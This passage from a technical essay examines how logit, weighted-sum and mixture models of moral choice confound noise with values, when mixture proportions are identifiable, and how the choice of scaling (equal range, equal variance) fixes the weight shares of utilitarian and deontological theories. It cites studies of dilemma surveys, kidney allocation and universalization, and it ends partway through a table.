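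Davis and colleagues applied the test to 318 people who had chosen between packages for protecting seabirds. They had deliberately put 68 people whose answers looked random in a separate group. The test rejected equal coefficients, with a statistic of 209.00 against a critical value of 11.07. It no longer rejected them once the groups' coefficients could differ by a constant factor (8.34 against 9.49). The estimated factor was about 0.00000002, so the random group looked like people who shared the others' values but answered with extreme noise. In a simulation with 5,000 people in each group, the test detected no difference apart from noise (p = 0.9995), even though one group attached no value to two of the four attributes. Similarly, someone who gives no weight to moral violations could be mistaken for someone who shares her neighbours' ethics but answers carelessly.

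The algebra favours Hess and Rose, since it holds for any logit model that is linear in its coefficients, however much data there is. They accept that researchers can learn about noise from information other than the choices. A model can let the scale depend on measured features of the person or the task, as Swait and Louviere's does, or use a separate measure of how engaged each respondent was with the survey. They warn that even then the scale may reflect differences in taste that the model leaves out.

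### Correlated estimates in cognitive models

Psychologists have met a related problem. Krefeld-Schwalb, Pachur and Scheibehenne (2020), in *Structural parameter interdependencies in computational models of cognition*, examined models that, like the weighted-sum model, combine a subjective value function with a probabilistic choice rule. The parameters of the two parts correlated strongly in models of risky choice, categorisation and memory. Their simulations showed that this makes estimates less accurate and makes it harder to detect differences between groups, or links between a parameter and variables outside the model.

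The running example has a simple form of this problem too. If a person with coefficients of 0.4 and 2.0 answers each of three dilemmas, with 4, 5 and 9 net lives at stake, 100 times, chance will make her estimated coefficients a little too high or too low. The standard formula for large samples gives a correlation of 0.94 between the two errors. They are correlated because the steepness is much harder to estimate than the point of indifference, and overestimating the steepness raises both coefficients. A thousand people with identical noise and ethics would therefore show a strong correlation between their estimated coefficients for lives and for violations. The exchange rate is estimated more precisely, with a standard error of about 0.33 lives on a value of 5, or 7%, compared with 16% and 19% for the coefficients.

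Krefeld-Schwalb and colleagues suggest changing the error part of the model. One possibility is a constant error rate regardless of the options, and another is to let the parameters vary randomly. These changes imply different accounts of what noise is. A constant error rate suits a person who sometimes presses the wrong key, whereas varying parameters suit a person whose priorities shift from one moment to the next.

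### Noise in one theory's inputs

The noise considered so far affects the whole sum, so dividing one coefficient by another cancels its effect. This fails if the noise enters through one theory's inputs. Suppose a researcher records how many more lives one option saves than the other, but the respondent acts on her own estimate of that difference. She may think, for example, that some of the people on the track could jump clear. Violations are less open to interpretation, since an option either involves killing someone or does not.

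Say that the lead in her mind averages zero over the survey, because the survey shuffles the two options, and that the recorded lead equals the lead in her mind plus an independent error. On average, the lead in her mind is then only a fraction r of the recorded one, where

r = variance of the lead in her mind / (variance of the lead in her mind + variance of the error)

If both standard deviations are two lives, r is one half. A recorded lead of 4 lives then corresponds on average to a lead of 2 in her mind, so her answers change about half as much with the recorded number as with the number in her mind. Statisticians call this attenuation. Her coefficient for lives falls from 0.4 to about 0.19, and her coefficient for violations falls from 2.0 to about 1.9. The remaining uncertainty about the number in her mind works like extra response noise, which is why the coefficients end up slightly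 below 0.2 and 2.0. Her exchange rate appears to be ten lives per violation, though she would accept five, and her utilitarian weight share drops from 17% to 9%.

If her misreadings were instead random and averaged zero at every stated number, they would only add to the overall noise. Both coefficients would shrink by the same factor, and the exchange rate would stay at five. Only the first kind of error makes a respondent look more deontological than she is. A researcher cannot tell from the choices which kind of error occurred, but could ask respondents how many people they thought would die.

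### How often people change their answers

In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked participants to judge the same acts in a series of sacrificial dilemmas three times, six to eight days apart. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) reports that research by the same pair found that 8–20% of participants switched between saying that someone should and should not sacrifice some people to save others.

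Boerstler and colleagues asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. In two studies, with 30 and 82 participants, people answered 60 of these questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients came up in every session, with the order of the patients and their features shuffled. In the larger study, participants gave their own more common answer at least 99% of the time on the three pairs that almost everyone agreed about, and 86–88% of the time on the three that divided opinion.

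One of those three pairs split the answers 53% to 47%. If every participant had chosen at random with those odds, a participant who saw the pair twenty times would have given her more common answer about 59% of the time, but the actual figure was 86%. Most of the disagreement was therefore between people who largely stuck to their answers, and fitting a single model to everyone's answers would have misclassified it as noise.

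Participants in the larger study also had to confirm each choice in a pop-up window, and on the repeated pairs they went back to change it less than 2% of the time. Accidental clicks are therefore unlikely to explain most of the cases where people gave different answers to the same pair. Answers were less stable when people found a comparison difficult and when they took longer to decide.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated this design on a larger scale, with 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions. On average, participants changed their answer to a repeated comparison 6–20% of the time, and more often when the comparison involved more trade-offs. The softmax rule predicts something like this, since reversals are common when one option scores only slightly higher than the other. But Keswani and colleagues also fitted a separate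 logistic model to each person's 60 answers in each session. The models agreed less the further apart the sessions were, which would not happen if each person had one set of values and a constant temperature.

Some participants seem to have simplified their rule over time, for example by considering fewer features of the patients. Others varied at random. A model that assumes fixed coefficients would treat both kinds of change as noise. Simplification can also look like a change of belief. If a respondent stops reading the number of lives because she is bored, her utilitarian coefficient will fall, and a researcher who treats coefficients as credences will report that she has become less confident in utilitarianism.

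### Errors, shifting rankings and conflict

Inconsistent answers could be mistakes about a single stable ranking of the options, or they could come from a ranking that changes. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober assume that a person draws a ranking at random from a collection of rankings each time she chooses. Birnbaum instead assumes that she has one true ranking throughout a block of questions and makes random errors in her answers, though the true ranking may change between blocks. The finding that models drift apart over sessions fits Birnbaum's account better, because independent draws from an unchanging collection would agree equally well however far apart the sessions were. The finding does not rule out draws from a collection that changes slowly.

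*Perspectives on Psychological Science* published a test of such accounts for moral choices, *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment*. The test concerns transitivity, the requirement that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The researchers compared three models for each of 28 individuals:

- One stable transitive ranking, with errors. The person chooses the option she ranks higher more often than not.
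- One stable transitive ranking, with tight limits on how often she may make errors.
- Uncertain preferences, which vary but are transitive every time.

The first and third models each allow patterns of choice that the other rules out. Suppose a person is equally likely to have the ranking ABC, BCA or CAB in mind. She then chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A two thirds of the time each. This fits the third model, since every ranking she draws is transitive, but not the first, because no single ranking puts A above B, B above C and C above A. Now suppose she chooses A over B and B over C 90% of the time each, but A over C only 60% of the time. This fits the first model but not the third. If 90% of her rankings put A above B and 90% put B above C, at least 80% must do both, and those rankings also put A above C. The third model therefore requires her to choose A over C at least 80% of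 the time.

Everyone's data were consistent with both the first and the third model. The second model, in which people follow a single ranking with rare slips, performed poorly. A Bayesian comparison, which weighs how well each model predicts the data against how many patterns it allows, favoured the third. This is evidence from a small group that the ranking behind noisy moral choices shifts.

The result is less help for interpreting a temperature. The fresh errors behind the softmax rule already give the chooser a new transitive ranking each time, and the formula is the same whether those errors are lapses or real shifts in what she values. If one person's threshold varied from day to day with the same logistic distribution as the thresholds in the population of perfectly consistent people, and she answered perfectly by each day's threshold, her coefficients would also be 0.4 and 2.0.

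Her credence itself might vary. If one violation converts to five lives, a credence of one third in utilitarianism puts her threshold at ten net lives, and a credence of two thirds puts it at 2.5. If she wavered between these credences, she would give inconsistent answers, and the fitted temperature would absorb changes in credence, which the researcher hoped to read from the coefficients.

Some results fit none of these models. *Moral preference reversals* (2024) reports that moral judgments can reverse completely when the task changes, which suggests that people sometimes construct them on the spot. Noise around fixed values could not produce that, because people would still favour the higher-valued option more often in every task. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) reports something similar in interviews, where four people changed their minds about whether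 a feature of a kidney patient mattered while they were reasoning aloud. Two of them reversed their view on whether having dependants matters when an interviewer asked for their reasons.

The remaining possibility is conflict between strong reasons on both sides. Flanigan and Si looked for it in transcripts of 20 interviews about kidney allocation, each covering three comparisons. They coded signs such as going back and forth, hedging, and discomfort with choosing. Eighteen interviewees showed at least one sign, and eight showed signs on two or more comparisons. These signs are weak evidence of conflict, since someone may hedge out of politeness.

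In their model, a person is in conflict when the total weight of reasons is large and the balance between the two sides is small compared with that total. If she needs the balance to reach a quarter of the total, the respondent with coefficients of 0.4 and 2.0 is in conflict whenever killing saves between four and eight net lives. At eight, the reasons weigh 3.2 and 2.0, so the balance is 1.2 and a quarter of the total is 1.3. It is an open question what she does when a survey makes her choose anyway. She might toss a coin, or she might fall back on the consideration that matters most to her, in which case she would refuse to kill throughout this range.

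Flanigan and Si simulated such behaviour for 40 random sets of true weights on five features, with a learner that assumed ordinary softmax noise. They measured the error in the estimated weights as a percentage of the largest possible error, and decision quality as the percentage of the available value that the learned rule lost.

| How a simulated person resolves indecision | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
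|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Follows the weightiest consideration that decides the case | 1.1% | 17% |
| Picks the option most like herself | 2.6% | 39% |

The errors in the weights were 14–24% across the three, but the average losses were small. The learned weights were wrong in size but mostly kept roughly the right proportions to each other, which is enough for most decisions but not for reading the weights as credences. When people followed their weightiest consideration, the learner gave the top feature 0.13 too much weight on average, out of a total of 1, and overstated it in 38 of the 40 runs. A researcher who treated those weights as degrees of belief would conclude that people are more confident in their favourite theory than they are.

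Flanigan and Si used simulations to measure how much a learner gains when people can report indecision. With the thresholds for indifference and conflict both at 0.4, a learner that used these reports had a total error in the weights of 0.014 after 100 questions. The error was 0.16 for a learner given only forced answers, even though those answers followed the softmax rule exactly, and 0.34 for a learner that discarded the undecided answers. Letting people specify whether they were indifferent or conflicted, instead of just undecided, helped very little. The advantage of reporting indecision disappeared in the most extreme setting, where the simulated people were undecided on nearly every question.

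These simulated people reported their state of mind faithfully, apart from some noise, and the learner chose its questions to be informative. Flanigan and Si acknowledge that real respondents might choose "undecided" to avoid the effort of thinking. The extra option would then add a new kind of noise that depends more on respondents' patience than on their ethics.

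## Mixture models: each answer follows one theory

In the weighted-sum model a person weighs all the theories together each time she answers, whereas in a mixture model each answer follows a single theory. Written out with one softmax per theory, the probability of choosing option A over option B in a mixture is

P(A) = π₁ / (1 + exp(−D₁ / τ₁)) + π₂ / (1 + exp(−D₂ / τ₂)) + …

D₁ is again A's lead on theory 1, τ₁ is the temperature of the answers that follow theory 1, and π₁ is that theory's mixing proportion. A mixing proportion may describe a population in which each person always follows one theory, or one person who follows different theories in different answers.

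The formula needs no conversion rate between lives and violations. It divides lives by a temperature in lives and violations by a temperature in violations, so both results are numbers without units. But this only helps if the answers determine the temperatures, and whether they do depends on the dilemmas in the survey.

The two kinds of model can make different predictions. The respondent in the running example chose to kill 40% of the time at four net lives, 50% at five and 83% at nine. No mixture of a theory that counts only lives and a theory that counts only violations can produce these figures. More than half of the answers that follow the first theory are to kill whenever the net number of lives is above zero, and the number of lives has no effect on answers that follow the second. A mixture that gives 40% at four lives can therefore reach at most about 50% at nine.

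### When the answers determine the proportion

Suppose that killing one person would save a thousand. Almost all answers that follow the utilitarian theory will favour killing. If almost all answers that follow the deontological theory oppose it, the share in favour is about equal to the utilitarian proportion, so a share of 60% implies a proportion of about 0.60, whatever the temperatures and units. This works only because the theories disagree. If both gave the same answer, the share in favour would be about the same for every proportion.

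The opposite case is a dilemma where the value gaps are small compared with the temperatures. The softmax curve is almost a straight line near its centre, where 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) is about 1/2 + x/4. (At x = 0.5 the line gives 0.625 and the curve 0.622.) Putting the line into the mixture gives

P(A) ≈ 1/2 + (π₁ / τ₁) × D₁ / 4 + (π₂ / τ₂) × D₂ / 4

The proportions and temperatures now appear only as the ratios π₁/τ₁ and π₂/τ₂. These ratios play the same role as the coefficients of a weighted sum, and with two theories they leave one unknown undetermined. The next table shows two mixtures with the same ratios.

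| | First mixture | Second mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian proportion | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Utilitarian temperature | 10 lives | 5 lives |
| Deontological temperature | 4 violations | 6 violations |
| Share choosing to kill, 2 net lives | 49.4% | 49.3% |
| Share choosing to kill, 50 net lives | 72% | 59% |

At two net lives, the mixtures differ by about 0.03 percentage points, so a researcher would need more than ten million answers to tell them apart reliably. At 50 net lives, a few hundred answers would be enough.

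A survey that covers small and large stakes can recover the utilitarian proportion, π, from the height of the curve. With the number of violations held at one, deontological answers favour killing at a constant rate, q. When killing one person saves one other, the net gain is zero, so the utilitarian answers split evenly and the overall rate is π/2 + (1 − π) × q. When killing saves a huge number, the overall rate is π + (1 − π) × q. π is therefore twice the difference between the two rates.

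For example, suppose that 30% of answers favour killing at zero net lives, 41.6% at five and 55% at 50. The rise from 30% to 55% is half the proportion of utilitarian answers, so that proportion is 0.5. At 50 net lives the utilitarian half of the answers contributes 50 percentage points and the other half contributes 5, so q is 0.1. At five net lives the utilitarian half contributes 36.6 points, so 73% of its answers favour killing. A softmax gives 73% when the lead equals the temperature, so the temperature is five lives. If the researcher counted lives in tens, the temperature would be 0.5 and the proportion would stay at 0.5.

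Such an estimate is rough unless the survey is large. With 100 answers to each dilemma, the standard error of the proportion is about 0.14, and reducing it to 0.03 takes about 2,000 answers to each. The other half of the answers is also loosely defined, because it contains every answer that doesn't depend on the number of lives. A rate of 0.1 could come from rule-followers who occasionally accept the killing, or from strict rule-followers mixed with some people who are guessing. The figures would be the same, for example, if 40% of all answers followed the rule without exception and 10% were coin tosses.

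Economists often include guessing in their models. *Position Uncertainty in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (2025), an experiment on cooperation, fits a mixture of preference types with random-utility noise and adds a "tremble", a chance that a person errs regardless of the stakes. A moral survey would have to vary the number of violations as well as the number of lives to separate trembles from deontological answers.

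### A shared temperature

Researchers who fit a weighted sum can set the temperature to 1 without losing predictive power. But in a mixture, setting both theories' temperatures to 1 is an assumption that affects the estimated proportion of answers that follow each theory.

Take a single dilemma in which the utilitarian theory favours acting by 5 units and the deontological theory opposes it by 1 unit. With a temperature of 1, a utilitarian answer favours acting with probability 0.993 and a deontological answer with probability 0.269. If 60% of people act, then

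0.60 = π × 0.993 + (1 − π) × 0.269

and the utilitarian proportion is (0.600 − 0.269) / (0.993 − 0.269) = 0.46. But the unit of the deontological theory is arbitrary. If the researcher counts the violation as 3 units, a deontological answer favours acting with probability 0.047, and the proportion becomes 0.58.

| Units for the violation | Probability that a deontological answer favours acting | Utilitarian proportion |
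|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.378 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.047 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.60 |

The proportion levels off at 0.60, where the deontological answers are practically certain. Changing the utilitarian unit can distort the proportion more. If the 5 units are lives and the researcher counts them in tens, the utilitarian lead shrinks to 0.5. With the violation at 1 unit, the same 60% of people then produce a proportion of 0.94.

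Using a shared temperature means assuming that a lead of one life makes utilitarian answers exactly as consistent as a lead of one violation makes deontological answers. Giving each theory its own temperature removes this assumption. If the researcher triples the deontological units, the deontological temperature also triples, so the ratio D₂/τ₂ stays the same and the proportion stays at 0.46. But there are now three unknowns, and the single dilemma above yields only one choice rate. The separate temperatures can offset the change of units only if the survey varies the stakes enough to estimate them, as the three dilemmas with 0, 5 and 50 net lives did.

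### Proofs about identification

Mathematicians have studied when exact choice probabilities determine a mixture uniquely. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*, consider two types of people who compare items in pairs. Each type has its own score for every item and chooses between two items by the softmax rule. Nobody records which type gave which answer. They prove that with five or more items the choice probabilities determine the scores of both types, except in special cases that randomly drawn scores would almost never produce.

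Four items are too few when the proportion is also unknown. They make six pairs, which give six choice probabilities, but there are seven unknowns (three relative scores for each type, plus the proportion). Five items give ten probabilities and nine unknowns. Counting alone doesn't prove that the solution is unique, and Zhang and colleagues needed algebraic geometry to show that. *Learning an arbitrary mixture of two multinomial logits* (2020) had already shown that identification rarely fails for mixtures of two softmax models, but it left open whether the proportion could be identified together with the scores.

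The proof holds only up to reordering, so researchers can recover two types from the answers but not their labels. In the mixture formula for moral theories, the researcher supplies the labels by deciding in advance that one softmax depends on lives and the other on violations.

Earlier proofs generally needed richer data, such as several comparisons known to come from the same type of person, or choices among three options. Many moral surveys record who gave each answer. A researcher can use this information only if she assumes that each person follows one theory throughout, rather than switching between answers, because then all of a person's answers come from the same softmax.

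Li, Zhang and Bing (2026), in *Nonparametric Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Mixtures of Logistic Regressions*, study mixtures in which options have measured features, such as numbers of lives and violations, and each component has its own coefficients on those features. They prove that the choice probabilities determine the components' proportions and coefficients if the features vary continuously in every direction around zero, no two components have exactly opposite coefficients, and no component has all its coefficients at zero, which would make its choices coin tosses.

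The mirror-image condition matters for questions that divide people. Suppose a survey asks whether a car should spare a younger or an older person, and 70% of respondents favour the young while 30% favour the old, equally strongly. Because the softmax is symmetric, an equal mix of opposite preferences gives a choice probability of one half in every case. The choice probabilities are therefore the same as if 40% favoured the young and 60% chose at random. Anonymous answers, however many there are, can't distinguish a divided population from a largely indifferent one, but repeated answers from the same people could.

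The continuity condition fails in most sacrificial dilemmas because lives and killings come in whole numbers. However, the condition is sufficient and may not be necessary. The simple mixture of a lives-only theory and a violations-only theory has far fewer unknowns than the general model, and three dilemmas were enough to recover it in the worked example above.

### Sorting people by their pattern of answers

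Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020), in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, came close to fitting a mixture of moral theories. They studied universalization, judging an act by what would happen if everyone felt free to do it. In their main story, John wants to use a powerful new fishing hook. If a few people use it, nobody is harmed, but if many do, the fish die out. John knows that no one else will actually use the hook. The question is whether it matters how many others would like to use it.

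A theory based on actual outcomes gives the same answer however many people are interested, and so does one based on existing rules. Under universalization, the act becomes wrong once so many people are interested that the fish population would collapse if they all did it. This disagreement makes the proportion measurable.

In one experiment with about 600 people, 76% thought John's act acceptable when nobody else was interested, and 44% when everyone else was. Levine and colleagues took the 32-point difference as a rough estimate of how many people universalize. This is the near-certainty calculation again, and it gives a lower bound, because noise makes the acceptance rate among universalizers change by less than 100 points. If 90% of universalizers accepted the act in the first case and 10% in the second, the 32-point difference would imply that 40% of people universalize.

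A second experiment varied the number of interested people over six values, from 0 to 19, for each participant. Of 700 recruits, 350 passed the control questions. Of these, 55% always found the act acceptable, 18% never did, and 27% gave answers that varied. Levine and colleagues arrived at these figures by counting patterns, without fitting a mixture. They then fitted a softmax to the varying group alone:

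P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + exp(τ × (U(0) − U(n)) + β))

U(n) is how well things would go if all n interested people used the hook. They call τ the temperature, though a larger τ here means less noise, so it is the inverse of a temperature in the usual sense. β is a bias towards one answer when the two outcomes are equally good. (A bias term in the utilitarian softmax would also let a mixture reproduce the running example, but the theory would then no longer count only lives.)

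They tried two measures of U. One was idealised, with a value of 0 on one side of the threshold and 1 on the other. The other was the average rating that a separate group gave each outcome, on a scale from −50 to 50. The ratings fitted better, with an AIC of 609 against 621. AIC is a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters, and lower is better. Changing the scale did not affect the 27%, because that figure comes from counting.

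Fixing τ at 1 and estimating the proportion from the first experiment would have been a serious mistake. With τ at 1 and U coded as 0 and 1, a universalizer's probability of accepting the act could fall by at most 24 points across the threshold, so even a population of only universalizers could not have produced the observed drop of 32 points.

A weakness of counting patterns is that a single slip moves a person into the varying group. If nobody universalized but everyone slipped on 5% of their answers, 26% of people would vary at least once in six answers, close to the 27% that Levine and colleagues found. Slips can't explain all the variation, because they would be spread evenly over the six questions, whereas acceptance in the varying group fell mostly at the threshold. Some of the 27% may still be careless followers of another theory.

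The same researchers also tested children aged 4 to 11. Of the 180 who judged two stories, 26 accepted the act only when no one else was interested, as universalization predicts. Another 11 did the reverse, which none of the theories predicts. If accidental switches are equally common in both directions, about 15 children (26 minus 11), or 8%, were universalizing in a way this test could detect.

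The uniform groups are even harder to label. Someone who always accepts the act may be looking at actual outcomes or may see no rule against it. Someone who always rejects it may be following a rule or may think that even one person using the hook would make things worse, as 14.6% of the separate group of raters did. We can learn from the counts how many people follow a theory on which other people's wishes are irrelevant, but not which theory they follow.

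### Bargainers and rule-followers

Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues applied a similar method to contractualism, the family of theories on which an act is acceptable if those affected would agree to it, in *When rules are over-ruled* (2024). In their scenario, a stranger offers Hank money to damage his neighbour's property, for instance by painting the neighbour's front door blue. A contractualist might accept if the money would cover the compensation the neighbour would demand. Each of the 360 participants saw either one offer, from $100 to $1 million, or a threat to shoot Hank's son, and judged ten kinds of damage. A separate group of 100 said how much compensation they would want.

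Most participants (59.7%) rejected every request, and Levine and colleagues say these participants fit a strict rule against damaging other people's property. They modelled the log-odds of acceptance as a weighted sum of the logarithms of the offer and of the compensation demanded, first for everyone and then for the 123 people who had not rejected every request. Both analyses leave out the threat to Hank's son. The model represents noise only through the overall size of the coefficients, and both terms are in log dollars, so their units are comparable.

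| | Everyone | Without those who rejected every request |
|---|---|---|
| Log of the offer | 0.136 | 0.073 |
| Log of the compensation demanded | −0.212 | −0.359 |

If the people who rejected everything would have done so at any price, they should be about equally common at every offer, and removing them should make both coefficients larger in size. The coefficient for compensation did grow, but the one for the offer nearly halved. This is probably because more people rejected everything when the offer was low, so some apparent rule-followers would probably have accepted a higher offer. The evidence is modest, since the smaller coefficient is only just statistically significant (p < 0.05). Levine and colleagues also suggest that some of these people may be bargainers who put a lot of weight on keeping rules, and they note that the vast majority accepted the damage when it would save Hank's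 son.

The acceptability judgments could not distinguish contractualism from maximising total welfare, because both predict that people accept more often as the offer grows and the damage shrinks. So another study offered its 163 participants answers on which the theories differ. In the study's scenario, Hank can accept $1 million to paint the house of a stranger, Steve. Another stranger, Carol, has had her house painted by accident.

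- 42.3% said Hank should accept and give some of the money to Steve, as contractualism predicts.
- 41.7% said he should refuse.
- 1.8% said he should accept and give the money to charity, which would do the most good in total.
- 3.7% said he should accept and keep the money.

Most of the rest wanted to give money to both Steve and Carol. Each theory implies a different answer here, so the share of people giving each answer estimates that theory's mixing proportion without any temperature or unit of value. Anyone who chose an answer by accident is still counted under the theory that implies it.

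### People who switch theories

In both papers, Levine and colleagues allow that the same person may use different methods on different occasions. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* that AI systems should decide case by case whether to follow a rule, universalize or simulate a negotiation, weighing each method's accuracy against the resources it requires. They cite evidence that people do something similar.

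If that is right, the mixing proportion depends on the dilemma, with more rule-following in routine cases and more bargaining in unusual ones with high stakes. A proportion estimated from a survey would then reflect the survey's dilemmas as much as the people who answered them. A changing proportion would also undermine the calculation from the height of the curve. If more answers follow the utilitarian theory when more lives are at stake, the curve rises partly because the proportion changes, and a model with a constant proportion will fit that rise with a larger constant utilitarian share or a higher temperature.

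### Types that combine several concerns

Economists fit mixture models by maximum likelihood, but the types in these models seldom follow a single theory. *Social preferences or moral concerns* (2025) studies the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to split a sum of money and the other can reject the split, leaving both with nothing. Each type has its own concern for inequality and its own positive degree of Kantian morality, a preference for acting as one would want everyone to act. In the three-type model, 33% of people have no detectable social preferences and a degree of morality of 0.22. Another 38% belong to a type that also appears in the two-type model, where it makes up 39%.

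*Doing the right thing (or not) in a lemons-like situation* found the same in its neutral condition, where the two types had degrees of morality of 0.116 and 0.342. Both types are partly Kantian, so the second type's share of about 45% is not the proportion of Kantians. Within each type the model is a weighted sum, so the type's noise and values are confounded, as in any logit model. Measuring every concern in money at least gives the terms a common unit.

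The number of types is also an assumption. In *Social preferences or moral concerns*, the Normalized Entropy Criterion selects two types and the Integrated Completed Likelihood selects three, although both are standard criteria that reward sorting people cleanly into types. Van Leeuwen and Alger had found the same in earlier work. A 33% share for a type that exists only in the three-type model is hard to interpret as a fact about the population.

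Li and colleagues avoid choosing the number of components in advance. Their method starts with many random sets of coefficients, then alternates between adjusting them to improve the fit and recalculating the proportion assigned to each. Their baseline simulation starts with 64 sets, although the true mixture has four components, and uses 18,000 answers. With suitable settings, the squared error in the predicted choice probabilities falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of answers. Recovering the proportions is harder, and the method's guarantees weaken as components become rarer or more alike. The two mixtures in the first table above are an extreme case, because they predict almost the same answers at two net lives even though their utilitarian proportions are 0.50 and 0.25.

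## How scaling choices fix comparisons between theories

The researcher's choice of units can change a theory's weight share even when the respondent's answers stay the same. If the researcher counts lives one at a time, the respondent with coefficients of 0.4 per net life and 2.0 per violation has a utilitarian share of 17%. If the researcher counts lives in groups of five, the first coefficient becomes 2.0 and the share becomes 50%. Reading either share as a credence means assuming that the unit chosen for one theory matters as much as the unit chosen for the other.

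### Four codings of the same answers

Suppose the survey has twenty dilemmas, each a choice between acting and doing nothing. In ten of them acting means killing one person, and in the other ten it breaks no rule. In each group of ten, acting saves a net 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 lives, and each of the four middle numbers comes up twice. Net lives saved then have a range of 10 and a standard deviation of 3, while violations have a range of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5.

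Researchers often put such variables on a common scale by dividing each one by its standard deviation or range. Dividing net lives by 3 triples their coefficient to 1.2, and dividing violations by 0.5 halves their coefficient to 1.0.

| Scaling | Coefficient for lives | Coefficient for violations | Utilitarian share | Lives that one violation is taken to equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives counted singly | 0.4 | 2.0 | 17% | 1 |
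| Lives counted in fives | 2.0 | 2.0 | 50% | 5 |
| Both divided by standard deviation | 1.2 | 1.0 | 55% | 6 |
| Both divided by range | 4.0 | 2.0 | 67% | 10 |

All four rows give the same probability for every dilemma. They differ in what they assert when someone reads the share as a credence:

- Lives counted singly: killing one person is as serious as the loss of one life, each judged by its own theory.
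- Lives counted in fives: the killing is as serious as the loss of five lives.
- Equal standard deviations: half a violation is as serious as the loss of three lives, so a whole one is as serious as the loss of six.
- Equal ranges: the gap between killing and not killing is as large as the gap between saving ten people and saving no one.

For a conversion rate of k lives per violation, the share is k / (k + 5), where 5 is the respondent's exchange rate. A researcher can therefore get any share between 0 and 1 by choosing k.

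The share equals the respondent's credence only if k is the rate she uses when she weighs the two theories. Philosophers have proposed several ways of setting such rates, but most are asking how the theories really compare, or how a person should decide if they don't compare at all, not which rate a respondent uses. Even a correct proposal would justify reading shares as credences only for respondents who follow it.

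### Equal range

Dividing by the range corresponds to the philosopher Ted Lockhart's Principle of Equity among Moral Theories, which treats the best available option as equally good on every theory and the worst as equally bad. Lockhart calls it a "principle of fair competition among moral theories" and compares it to an election in which every vote counts the same however strongly the voters feel.

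Andrew Sepielli objects that the choice of maximum and minimum is arbitrary, since one could just as well equalise the gap between the best option and the average one. MacAskill and colleagues add that the principle gives too much influence to theories that sort options into only two categories. They imagine that Sophie has a credence of 1% in an absolute ban on lying and 99% in a utilitarian theory whose best possible outcome is saving 10 billion people and whose worst is condemning 10 billion people to lives of agony. A murderer comes to her door, and a lie would save her family. If the two theories have equal ranges of value across all possible outcomes, the lie is as bad as condemning the 10 billion, so she must tell the truth, even if her credence in the ban were only 0.000001%.

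The deontological theory in the running example also has only two categories, since an act either breaks the rule or does not. Equal-range scaling therefore makes a violation equivalent to ten lives, while equal-variance scaling makes it equivalent to six. The more serious a violation is on a given scaling, the less credence in deontology it takes to explain the same answers, so the fitted deontological share is 33% with equal-range scaling and 45% with equal-variance scaling.

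Lockhart applies his principle separately to each decision. With only two options, the number of lives then makes no difference, because the utilitarian gap is always rescaled to match the deontological one. A person who followed the principle would choose to kill equally often whether the net saving was four lives or nine. The respondent in the example chose to kill 40% of the time at four net lives and 83% at nine, so she is not rescaling each dilemma separately.

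Rescaling each decision separately also changes how the same two theories compare from one decision to the next. Tarsney notes in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison* that this can require someone to knowingly take a course of action that is worse than an alternative on every theory she finds credible. Sepielli described a version that uses the best and worst conceivable options instead. This keeps the comparison constant, but it doesn't work for a theory that counts lives, because such a theory has no best conceivable option. In a survey, the range of net lives is finite only because the researcher capped it at ten.

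### Equal variance

*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, by Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, starts from the same aim of giving every theory an "equal say" and asks which rescaling achieves it. Their answer, tentatively, is to give all theories the same variance across the options, which amounts to dividing each one by its standard deviation. (The 2020 paper on reinforcement learning under moral uncertainty adapts this rule for a learning system.)

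MacAskill and colleagues give two arguments for scaling theories to have equal variance. The first measures a theory's influence on a decision by how far its ratings are from uniform, since a theory that rates all options alike has no influence. If a theory rates two options 1 and 4, for example, the nearest uniform rating gives 2.5 to both. For any number of options, the distance to the nearest uniform rating is proportional to the standard deviation, so equal influence means equal variance. The second argument borrows the idea of voting power. If a person raises her credence in one theory by a tiny amount, her decisions should improve, by that theory's own measure, by the same expected amount whichever theory it is. MacAskill and colleagues report a proof that only equal variance achieves this if the same scaling is used to make the decisions and to measure the improvement.

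Variance is one of several measures of spread. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also consider the average distance from the median option and the average distance between any two options. On the twenty dilemmas, these give utilitarian shares of 51% and 58%. Sepielli's gap between the best option and the average one gives 67%, the same as the range. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues formalise "equal say" in two ways, and under each they can derive more than one of these methods from reasonable assumptions. They favour variance because it is the only one they can derive under both.

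The main objection to all such methods is that they don't allow one theory to have more at stake than another. MacAskill and colleagues raise this objection, though they defend equal variance for some purposes. They describe two utilitarian theories that differ only over whether animals count. If an animal has half the value of a human, a world of 100 humans is worth 100 on both theories, and adding 800 animals raises its value to 500 only on the theory that counts animals. Equalising the ranges divides that theory's values by five, so the 100 humans are now worth 20 on it. Someone who came to believe that animals matter would have to conclude that humans matter less than she had thought. Equal variance has a similar effect.

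MacAskill and colleagues use equal variance only where there is no fact about how two theories compare, as a fair way to decide anyway. On their view, the statement that a violation is as serious as the loss of six lives would not be a true claim about ethics. It could still describe how a respondent makes up her mind, but only if she knew the standard deviation of the numbers in the survey, which she can't know when she answers the first dilemma.

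### The choice of dilemmas

The range and the standard deviation depend on the survey's choice of dilemmas as much as on the theories. Suppose the researcher adds a twenty-first dilemma, in which killing one person saves 41, a net gain of 40. The fitted model gives the respondent a probability of 0.999999 of choosing to kill, so her answer gives the researcher almost no information. The coefficients stay at about 0.4 and 2.0, but the shares change a lot.

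| | Twenty dilemmas | Twenty-one dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Range of net lives | 10 | 40 |
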